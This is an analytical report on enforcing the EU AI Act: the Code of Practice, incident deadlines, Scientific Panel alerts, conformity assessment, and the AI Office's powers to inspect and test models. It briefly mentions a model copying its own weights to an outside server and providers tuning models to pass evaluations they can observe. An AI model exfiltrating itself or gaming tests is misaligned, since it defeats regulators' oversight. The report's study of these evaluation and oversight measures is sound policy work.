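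Outside evaluators normally test the model as well, although the Code allows exceptions, for example if the provider can't find qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence.

The provider puts the results in a *model report* and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, so the AI Office can examine the provider's reasoning as well as the test scores.

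| Step | Timing under the Code |
|---|---|
| Confirm the safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Send the model report | By release; up to 15 business days later in some cases, with an interim report first |
| Update the report | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions; sooner if the original safety argument weakens |
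| Review the framework | At least once a year |

Suppose a lab learns on 1 March that its new model will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on 15 March and plans to release the model in June, it must confirm its framework by 12 April. The AI Office then has several weeks to read the framework, but it may not receive the report on the model itself until release day. The Code gives the AI Office no power to approve or block the launch in advance. If the AI Office finds the report unconvincing, it has to use its legal powers to demand information or evaluate the model.

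### Reporting incidents

The Code also sets fixed deadlines for reporting model incidents, for which the Act's only time limit is "without undue delay". The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Article 73 of the Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems.

| Incident | Model with systemic risk, under the Code | High-risk system, under the Act |
|---|---|---|
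| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

After the first report on a model, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

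The row on cybersecurity matters most for the newest models. The Act defines a *serious incident* by its consequences, such as a death or damage to property. A model that copies its own weights to an outside server may not have had any of these consequences yet. The Code expressly includes that case, but a developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that the Act doesn't require a report.

Incident reports can also miss problems, because a model's developer may not know what happens inside another company's product, particularly if that company runs an open model on its own servers. The AI Office therefore needs other sources of information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for *downstream providers*, the companies that build products on someone else's model.

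Under Article 75(1a), the provider of a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office sends the report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the market surveillance authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. The provider must also investigate the cause, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

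This gives the AI Office one file on a system that causes trouble in several countries, but the information may go to the wrong national authority. Suppose a lab's hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants in Portugal, and the lab's representative is in Ireland. Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but doesn't mention the Portuguese one, which is closer to the victims. The AI Office could easily fix this by sending reports to both authorities. It has until December 2027, when the requirements for such systems start to apply, to set up a routine for this.

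### Signatories and other providers

Most large Western developers have signed the Code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

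The AI Office mainly checks whether signatories do what the Code requires. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing the Code, unlike following a harmonised standard, doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A signatory can therefore still breach the Act, for instance if it writes a good framework and then ignores it.

The Commission's guidelines suggest that other providers compare their own measures with the Code and explain the differences. The guidelines also warn that these providers may get more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

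In practice, the AI Office assesses both groups against the Code. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the AI Office assumed in its first information requests that a company had either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. This makes the AI Office's work easier because it can compare companies using one set of questions. It also gives companies a reason to sign even if they dislike parts of the text.

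Lighter checks for signatories are reasonable as long as the signatories send useful information, but would be a mistake if the AI Office treated a signature as evidence that a model is safe. The most capable models come largely from companies that have signed, so a regulator that spent most of its time on other companies would give those models too little attention.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

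The Scientific Panel can formally warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a *qualified alert* if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified as such. Only the panel can issue these alerts, so companies, campaigners and members of the public have to use the complaint channels or persuade panel members to act.

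*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 of the current 60. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact and give the facts and reasons for it.

Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask for measures such as new safeguards. It can ask for more information before it decides. If it chooses none of these measures, it must close the alert. If it acts, it must first inform the AI Board, and the panel's secretariat appoints three experts to advise on the case.

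The majority rule protects companies from a warning by a few experts with an unusual view, but it also makes a quick warning harder, since 31 people with other jobs have to study the evidence and agree. The most worrying evidence may be confidential, and the panel has little access to confidential material. An expert the secretariat has put in charge of a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a provider, but only with the backing of 20 members, a third of the panel. The office can refuse, and even if it agrees, only that expert and the colleagues assigned to the task may see the information.

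The rules also give panel members little support for finding problems themselves. Members may start preparing an alert at any time, but the European Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses to request information for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. Requiring a short public explanation, without trade secrets, would make it harder to ignore a serious warning.

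Letting a smaller group of experts raise an alert would make the system faster. A third of the panel might be a sensible threshold, because an alert carries no penalty and the AI Office still decides what to do. However, the office is already short of staff and would receive more weak alerts.

### The dispute over a code written with industry

Model providers helped write the Code that the AI Office uses to supervise them. They also had their own workshops with its drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry involvement and the wide discretion left to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

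The Commission replies that the companies didn't control the text, since thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted it with comments from about 1,000 stakeholders, including researchers and civil society groups as well as companies. The Code also can't reduce the duties in the Act. If the AI Office had found the Code inadequate, the Commission could have replaced it with binding common rules.

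The final Code gives the Commission some support. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and strong cybersecurity. Industry involvement therefore didn't make the Code weaker than the Act on every point. There is also a practical argument for involving the companies, which run the largest models and know which tests are feasible.

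However, the check on the Code has become less independent. Originally, the AI Office and the member states' AI Board were jointly responsible for assessing whether a code covered the legal duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission, which organised the drafting, makes that assessment and only has to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

The discretion the Code leaves to providers is a bigger problem than who attended the workshops. Each company defines the risk levels in its own framework and decides which are acceptable. If two labs found that their models were similarly helpful for a cyberattack, one could release its model and the other could hold its model back, and both would be following their frameworks. Pressure from a competitor may also tempt a company to loosen its limits, although it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

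Nobody yet knows the right limits, which is a good reason to keep exact limits out of the Act, but the AI Office could still publish a minimum standard for each of the four main risks and revise it every year. Companies could set stricter limits, and any company that wanted a looser one would have to convince the regulator first. To write such a standard, the AI Office would need enough of its own evaluators to know what the tests can and cannot detect.

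## Assessing high-risk systems before they reach the market

A developer can release a model without anyone's approval, even a model with systemic risk. A high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must first go through a conformity assessment, but the provider usually does the assessment itself. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office responsible for some assessments by outside bodies, though very few systems need one.

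### How a conformity assessment works

The provider of the ranking software starts with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. It has to identify and reduce the software's risks, use suitable training and test data, build in automatic logging, write clear instructions, and make sure people can oversee and overrule the software. The software must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The provider also needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

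The provider then has to show all this in its technical documentation. Annex IV, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the documentation to include the main design choices, the origin of the training data, the software's accuracy for particular groups of people, and signed and dated test reports. Small and mid-sized companies can use a simpler form.

The assessment takes one of two forms. Under *internal control*, the provider checks, without outside involvement, that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the documentation shows compliance with the requirements, and that it developed the software as documented.

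In an outside assessment, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation. It can see the training and test data where relevant, and can demand further tests or run its own. It can examine the trained model, including the weights, only after all other reasonable means have failed. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for the uses listed in the Act and up to five for regulated products. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

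After either kind of assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for compliance, and keeps the declaration for 10 years. It also adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. For most systems in the listed uses, the provider files an entry in an EU database, but the public can't see the entries for police and border systems.

The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count.

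This rule is hard to apply to products built on general-purpose models. If the provider of the ranking software switches to a newer model, the software may rank the same applicants differently. Under internal control, the provider decides whether that is a substantial modification, and nobody outside the company reviews the decision at the time. A provider with a certificate has to report such a change to the notified body, which decides instead.

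### When a system needs an outside assessment

The Act lists 25 high-risk uses across eight areas. Only three, all in biometrics, can require assessment by a notified body: identifying people at a distance, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and recognising emotions.

Suppose a lab uses its own model to build software that infers shoppers' emotions from camera footage. If harmonised standards cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and the lab has followed those standards fully, Article 43 lets it choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. It must use a notified body if the standards don't exist or if it has followed only part of them.

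Labs can also use internal control if they follow *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission can write if standards are late or inadequate. If the Commission publishes a standard with a restriction, the lab needs a notified body for the restricted part.

A standard counts only after the Commission has checked that it reflects the law and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The first one for the AI Act, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. But EVS, Estonia's standards organisation, says it mainly supports Article 17, on quality management. The lab's choice depends on standards for Articles 8 to 15, so EN 18286 alone doesn't let it avoid a notified body.

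The other 22 listed uses, including software that marks exams, scores borrowers or assesses evidence in asylum cases, need only internal control. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers limited outside assessment at first because professional certifiers have experience mainly with product safety, and these systems pose different kinds of risk. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses by delegated act, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

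Internal control is quick and cheap, and the provider knows its system best. But a company with a product ready for sale has little reason to look hard for problems. A regulator may see the documentation only after someone complains.

### How many systems the AI Office certifies

Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for assessing a high-risk system if the Office supervises that system and Article 43 requires an outside assessment. The provider applies to the Commission, which must give the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays it directly. The Commission can take the task away immediately if the notified body does it badly.

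| Type of high-risk system | Built on the provider's own model | Part of a very large platform or search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | AI Office, if Article 43 requires a notified body | AI Office, if Article 43 requires a notified body |
| Other listed uses | Internal control | Internal control |
| Regulated products | Outside the AI Office's remit | Apparently the AI Office, if the product needs an outside assessment |

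The lab's emotion software is in the first row of the table, but a lab's hiring tool never needs a certificate. A specialist company that builds facial recognition on its own narrow model doesn't meet the same-company rule, so it goes to a notified body without involving the AI Office. Few developers of general-purpose models also sell biometric products, so the AI Office may handle only a few certificates a year.

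That number could fall further. Once the missing standards are available, the lab can follow them and choose internal control, and the AI Office then has nothing to certify. Its role would grow only if the Commission extended outside assessment to more uses, or if more platforms added biometric features. The AI Board was still discussing pre-market conformity assessment on 17 September 2026, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026).

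Under Article 43, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. Article 75(1e) has no matching rule, so it is unclear who assesses a facial recognition system that a lab builds for the police.

### Regulated products

For a product such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's law, and the AI requirements become part of that procedure. A notified body for medical devices therefore assesses a lab's tumour-detection software. The software falls outside the AI Office's remit under the exception for regulated products.

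The platform rule has no such exception. Suppose a very large search engine adds a tool that checks photos of moles for cancer, and the tool counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Read literally, Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for that assessment. But medical device law lets the manufacturer apply to a notified body of its choice. One body with both approvals could do all the work, but the Commission would have to clarify who appoints it.

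The amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU also reduced the number of products that count as high-risk. AI that only improves convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery now has a separate regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do this, but only if it has also followed standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. If the AI standards are late, a manufacturer may therefore have to pay for an outside assessment it could otherwise have avoided.

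### Late standards and postponed dates

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The postponement happened mainly because standards and national authorities were late, and the two delays compound each other. Without standards, a biometric provider must use a notified body, but it may not find one if there are no national authorities to approve them. Under the original dates, some companies could have needed a certificate that nobody could issue.

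*What happened*, from the newsletter adamleonsmith, attributes the delay in the standards to their complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large committee. Some of the Act's requirements also had no counterpart in existing international work.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft standard if the earlier consultation went well (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). In that case, they would address comments from the consultation in the next version. This saves time, but the first version may have flaws that experts have already pointed out.

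The process has also drawn a complaint about secrecy. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules applied to the standards bodies and how diverse the committee's experts were. In November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for certification because the standards help determine which biometric systems can avoid outside scrutiny.

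To get more assessors, the amendment lets a certifier apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this. Notified bodies already approved under a product law can also assess the AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble describes their power to assess as lasting 18 months, so it would expire six months before the rules for products apply. Treating January 2028 as a deadline for applying makes more sense, but the Commission should confirm this.

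Even with more notified bodies, few may have the right expertise. Their approval to assess systems depends on codes for particular kinds of AI. To assess the lab's emotion software, a body would probably need one code for emotion recognition and another for systems built on general-purpose models.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing. Systems already on the market by then, except those intended for public authorities, are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new units of the same model. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027, although a chatbot that changes every few weeks would probably lose the exemption much sooner than a lift would.

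### Certifying a system and policing it later

If a certified system harms people, the AI Office may have to investigate a product whose assessment it was responsible for. Finding a serious fault could mean admitting that the assessment had failed.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of the danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft after leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after China, the EU and others had done so. But the EU's aviation agency had also approved the aircraft, and it still acted a day before the FAA. A regulator that both approves products and investigates them later can still correct a mistake, and its investigators have the advantage of already knowing the product.

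The AI Act has some safeguards. The notified body makes the technical assessment, a national authority approves and monitors that body, and the provider remains responsible for the system even after it is certified. However, the Act has no rule that separates the AI Office's certification staff from its investigators. It does have a similar rule for national notifying authorities, where the people who assess a notified body can't also decide whether to approve it. The AI Office could adopt the same separation without a change in the law.

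### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

A notified body that refuses too many certificates may lose customers. The Act therefore requires it to be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and bans it from consultancy that could create a conflict of interest. A provider can't apply to two bodies at once, and each body must tell the others about the certificates it refuses. The national authority can suspend or withdraw a notified body's approval, and the Commission can step in if the authority doesn't act.

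Similar rules failed to stop the French company PIP from filling breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a certificate from a German notified body. French inspectors discovered the fraud only in 2010. EU law now requires unannounced audits of companies that make such devices. The AI Act requires "periodic audits" but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

Drug companies also pay for the assessment of their products, but they pay the European Medicines Agency, which doesn't compete with other assessors for customers. Aircraft manufacturers similarly pay the EU's aviation agency. The main problem is therefore the company's freedom to choose its assessor, more than the fee itself.

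An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this. Esther Duflo and colleagues, who published the results in 2013, assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much paying auditors from a central fund mattered on its own.

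Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, show in a theoretical model how a company can meet every visible requirement and still do too little about harm. The company pays to reduce harm, but a regulator can punish it only if someone finds evidence. In their example, the probability of harm is 60% if the company does nothing. Without independent audits, it falls to 37% if customers can't easily switch to another product, and to 27% if switching is easier. With both easier switching and strong independent audits, it falls to zero.

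These numbers are illustrative, and Burnat and Davidson assume independent auditors, so their model can't show whether a notified body paid by the provider would work as well. It does suggest that documentation alone is a weak safeguard, which is a concern for the 22 uses under internal control.

Article 75(1e) could improve on the ordinary system because the Commission gives the work to the notified body. If the Commission chose the bodies by rotation, a provider couldn't look for the most lenient one. But Article 43 still lets the provider choose any notified body, so a company might challenge the Commission's choice. Lawmakers could settle this by stating that the Commission chooses and sending the fees through a central fund.

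### Whether models should need a licence

Conformity assessment applies only to systems, not to models. If models needed a licence, developers would have to get the regulator's approval before releasing them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate in May 2023 that the most capable models require a licence.

Licensing is most attractive where a mistake cannot be undone. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A licence would also give developers a reason to answer the regulator's questions quickly. At present, delay hurts the regulator more than the developer, because the model is already on sale.

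Medicines regulators can license drugs because they know fairly well what to test. A company tests a drug against a particular disease, and the regulator weighs the benefit against the side effects. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to test, and its abilities can grow after release if someone connects it to better tools. An AI regulator would also need agreed limits for risks such as cyberattacks, whereas the Code of Practice lets each company set its own.

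Licensing would take a lot of staff time too. If an evaluation took four people two months, every new model would be delayed at least that long, and longer if several labs applied at once. The delay would be harder on small developers than on large ones. The Commission would also face political pressure over each refusal, often from the US government. A licence for release would not prevent accidents during development or cover models that a lab uses only internally.

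A short waiting period for models with systemic risk would avoid some of these problems. A developer could send its model report 30 days before release, instead of on the day, and the AI Office could extend the wait if it found a serious gap. Otherwise the developer could release the model when the 30 days ended. Under EU merger control, companies must similarly wait before completing a large merger, but can go ahead if the Commission misses its deadline. Because the AI Office wouldn't have to certify that any model was safe, a waiting period is more realistic than full licensing for a safety unit of about 40 people.

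## Obtaining information, inspecting premises and testing models

Because developers don't need approval to release a model, the AI Office mostly has to find problems in models and AI systems that people already use. It can test a model in depth, but it can't search the developer's offices to investigate the model. When it investigates an AI system in its remit, such as a lab's own chatbot, it can also enter offices, copy files and question staff.

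### Asking for documents

Article 91 lets the Commission ask any provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to assess compliance. If a lab reports that its model did badly on a cyberattack test, the Commission can ask how many attempts the testers gave the model, which tools it could use, and which results the lab left out.

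A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lawyers may reply on the lab's behalf, but the lab remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

For AI systems, Article 75a provides for two kinds of information request. A company doesn't have to answer a *simple request*, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. It must answer a *decision*, which it can challenge in the Court of Justice. The AI Office sends a copy of either to the national authority where the company or its legal representative is based.

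Article 91 provides for only one kind of information request, and the provider must answer it. Mätzler reports that the AI Office nevertheless headed its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information". A provider that took this heading to mean a reply was voluntary would risk a fine.

The two tracks also differ on source code. The AI Office can demand full access to the documentation and training data of a high-risk system, but can see its source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 92 sets no such condition for models, so a lab has more legal protection for the code of its hiring tool than for the code of the model inside it.

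The AI Office may invite a provider to a *structured dialogue* about the provider's internal tests, safeguards and procedures before requesting information or access to a model. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted this step to be mandatory before any request for access, because the provider's existing documents might make deeper access unnecessary. The Commission kept it optional. A dialogue can clear up misunderstandings with little effort, but it also warns the provider that an evaluation may be coming, so the AI Office has good reason to skip it if it suspects that the provider is hiding something.

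### Testing a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office may evaluate a model. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

The first ground covers every general-purpose model, but the AI Office has to request documents before testing. The second has no such condition, so the AI Office can act faster in an emergency, but it covers only models that carry systemic risk. If a model that nobody has classified suddenly looks dangerous, the AI Office has to request documents or get the Commission to designate the model before testing it.

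Few governments have a similar power. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, but the most common form was self-assessment.

The Act mentions only access through interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the "procedural regulation". It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the AI Office gained its powers over models. The Commission can request access to:

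- the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluators' software send it questions automatically
- the provider's internal tools
- the source code
- the weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the state of the system while it is running, which evaluators may inspect and modify

The list isn't exhaustive, and access may include everything the provider's own employees can use. But the access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission's decision must specify the means, conditions and deadline.

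The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond and how many questions it must handle. This matters because some dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for an attack in one of every 10,000 answers to a particular question. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing those instructions:

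(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that a model gives about once in 10,000 times, an evaluator needs about 30,000 answers to the same question. Testing 500 questions this way requires 15 million answers. Collecting them takes about 174 days if the provider's interface allows 60 answers a minute, and less than two days if it allows 6,000.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions might train the model to pass the test.

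The AI Office can also order access to an AI system and an explanation of how it works, but Article 75a has no comparable list of what access includes. The article does give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority. Under EU product law, such an authority may buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Office could therefore open ordinary customer accounts with a chatbot and test it without telling the provider. Such tests would show how the chatbot responds to the public, though its filters may hide what the model could do without them.

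### What each level of access reveals

Researchers usually distinguish three depths of access to a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators can do at each depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material about the model and the company.

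| Access | What evaluators can use | What they can find out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Obvious dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards | They can try only a tiny share of possible questions |
| Grey-box | Also the probabilities behind each answer, some internal signals, and further training on chosen data | How likely rare answers are, and whether a little training brings out hidden abilities | They see only part of the model's internal workings |
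| White-box | Also all internal signals, and full control over further training | Whether the model represents something internally that it doesn't express, and dangerous behaviour that questions alone miss | Interpreting the signals is difficult, and the security risk is highest |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, internal test reports and logs | Whether the provider's account of the model is accurate and complete | Records don't reveal problems that the provider never looked for |

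A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Evaluators with grey-box access can use these probabilities to work out how likely a particular dangerous answer is, such as the rare instructions in the earlier example, without waiting for it to appear. They still have to know roughly which wording to look for.

Even black-box access varies widely in quality. An evaluator may get the public chatbot with its filters, or a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing the public version shows how well the safeguards work, while testing the helpful-only version shows what someone who stole the weights could do with them. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) wanted the regulation to mention both versions. The final text doesn't, but the Commission can still request a helpful-only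 version if the provider's employees can use one.

Access to the hosting infrastructure lets evaluators check that the model they are testing is the one customers use, and see which filters surround it.

The Code of Practice already requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the Code gives examples, including access to a model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. In practice, outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and the developer decides how much more to allow. The AI Office depends less on the developer's goodwill, because a provider that refuses it access risks a fine.

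Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while grey-box access might suit a significant jump in abilities and white-box access a model that goes far beyond earlier ones. This would be a reasonable starting point for the AI Office, since deeper access requires more resources from both sides. But nobody knows how large a jump is before testing, so the AI Office should be able to ask for deeper access if the first results are surprising.

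### Industry's objections

The Commission published a draft of the procedural regulation in March 2026. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access the draft would give the Commission "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to prefer access through an API and to use deeper access only as a last resort. It also argued that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU laws.

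BSA wanted to remove weights and source code from the list. It said that compulsory access would contradict developers' duty to guard their weights against theft. It also warned that governments with weaker security or hostile interests might make the same demand. In its view, the AI Office could achieve its aims through a controlled API, joint tests or a secure environment that left the weights with the developer.

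PPC Land (2026) quotes much of the draft, which makes it possible to compare the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, source code and employee-level access | On the list | Still on the list |
| Link between access and purpose | No explicit test | Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives |
| Provider's logs | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
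| Provider's view of the experts | No formal way to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Sharing of real-time data | Commission sets the method | Commission sets the method, but may first invite the provider to propose another |
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |

Industry therefore won some procedural changes but lost the main argument. A provider could still ask the Court of Justice to rule that Article 2 goes further than the AI Act allows. This would be hard to argue for source code, because Article 92 explicitly mentions it. The argument is more plausible for weights, but the Act's wording is open-ended and weights are an obvious part of "the general-purpose AI model".

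The security objection is more convincing. A copy of the weights on a government server gives thieves a second target, and the AI Office may not be able to protect it as well as the largest labs can. But according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can get many of the benefits of grey-box and white-box access without a copy, by using a special API or working at the developer's site. The AI Office should normally work this way and ask for a copy only if it has reason to think the provider is interfering with the tests.

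CCIA Europe also objected to switching off logs, because developers must by law keep models with systemic risk secure, and logs help to detect intruders. Uuk supported the power to switch them off, since a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model to them. Both concerns are valid, but they involve different records. To detect a theft, a provider needs to know who connected and how much data left its servers, not what the evaluators asked. The final text allows the Commission to disable logs only "to the extent necessary", so it can leave the security records on. The jointly agreed logging protocol that BSA suggested could achieve the same result.

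BSA also raised the practical problem that a provider may rent servers from a cloud company and have no right to let officials into them, and that thousands of other organisations may run an open model. The open model is the easier case, because the AI Office can download the weights and run them itself. Article 2 doesn't explain what happens if a cloud company refuses access to rented servers.

### Choosing independent experts

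The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Under Article 4 of the procedural regulation, it can publish a call for experts, keep a standing list of those who qualify, and later choose from that list without a new procedure. It can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or hire experts through public procurement. A standing list is most useful in urgent cases, when a new call could take longer than the tests.

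Experts must be independent of AI providers. To judge this, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers the expert's contracts with the company under evaluation and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare any interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security.

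A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, because the Commission only has to take it into account. Uuk contrasts this with the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who worked for drug companies in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, whose experts declare interests from the past five years. Uuk also points out that the draft overlooked research funding, free computing time and seats on advisory boards. The final text doesn't mention these either, although the new declaration of interests may reveal some of them.

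A three-year ban would shrink the already small pool of evaluators, so Uuk proposed a transition. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from industry as long as they cut all current ties. After that, ties to any model provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them, and the Commission would also consider ties to the company under evaluation from the previous three years.

Uuk also wanted to stop experts from taking a job with a model provider for 12 months after their appointment, but the Commission didn't adopt this rule. The rule would probably do more to protect independence than a longer look-back period, since an evaluator has a stronger reason to please a lab they hope to join next year than one they left last year. But it would put off some candidates, especially for appointments of only a few weeks, unless the Commission paid them for the restriction.

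Providers can now submit "reasoned observations" if they think an expert lacks independence or expertise. They can comment only on experts whom the Commission has already appointed, and the regulation doesn't pause the evaluation in the meantime. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the problem. This high standard stops providers from using objections to delay a case. (The dismissal rule refers to the wrong paragraph for these observations, but the intention is clear.)

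CCIA Europe objected to appointing members of the Scientific Panel as evaluators, because the panel also warns the AI Office about risky models. The Act names the panel as a source of evaluators, so excluding all its members would go against the law. It would also make the shortage of experts worse. But an expert who wrote an alert about a model shouldn't decide whether the alert was right. Article 3 doesn't rule this out, but the Commission could easily do so in its selection criteria.

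The association also worried that one expert might evaluate several competing companies and leak secrets between them. The final text lists previous evaluations for the Commission among the factors relevant to an expert's independence. Applying this factor strictly would exclude the people with the most experience, so the Commission should use it mainly to check whether an expert has become too dependent on its contracts.

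These rules cover only model evaluations. When the AI Office appoints outside experts or national officials to help investigate an AI system, Article 75a sets no look-back period or procedure for objections. The AI Office could apply the same criteria voluntarily.

### Inspecting premises

The AI Office can carry out remote or on-site inspections for the systems in its remit. Under the 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, AI Office officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy files on any device, ask staff for explanations and record their answers. They can also seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires. EU product law allows such visits without warning, though the AI Office must inform the national authority beforehand.

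Suppose former employees of a lab report that its chatbot manipulates vulnerable users, and that managers in the Dublin office knew. The AI Office could ask for the relevant emails, but the request would give the managers time to delete them. An unannounced inspection avoids this problem. If it lasts more than a day, officials can seal a room overnight so that nobody removes documents.

Sealing a door doesn't stop someone in another country from deleting files in the cloud. To guard against this, the AI Office can order the company to retain all data and documents the Office needs for the case. It would make sense to issue the order as soon as the officials arrive.

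If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help the AI Office and can call in the police. The AI Office cannot use force itself, so coercive measures still need national authorities, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. The AI Office can also ask a national authority to carry out the whole inspection in its country. The national officials then follow their own country's law, so the procedure may differ between Ireland and France.

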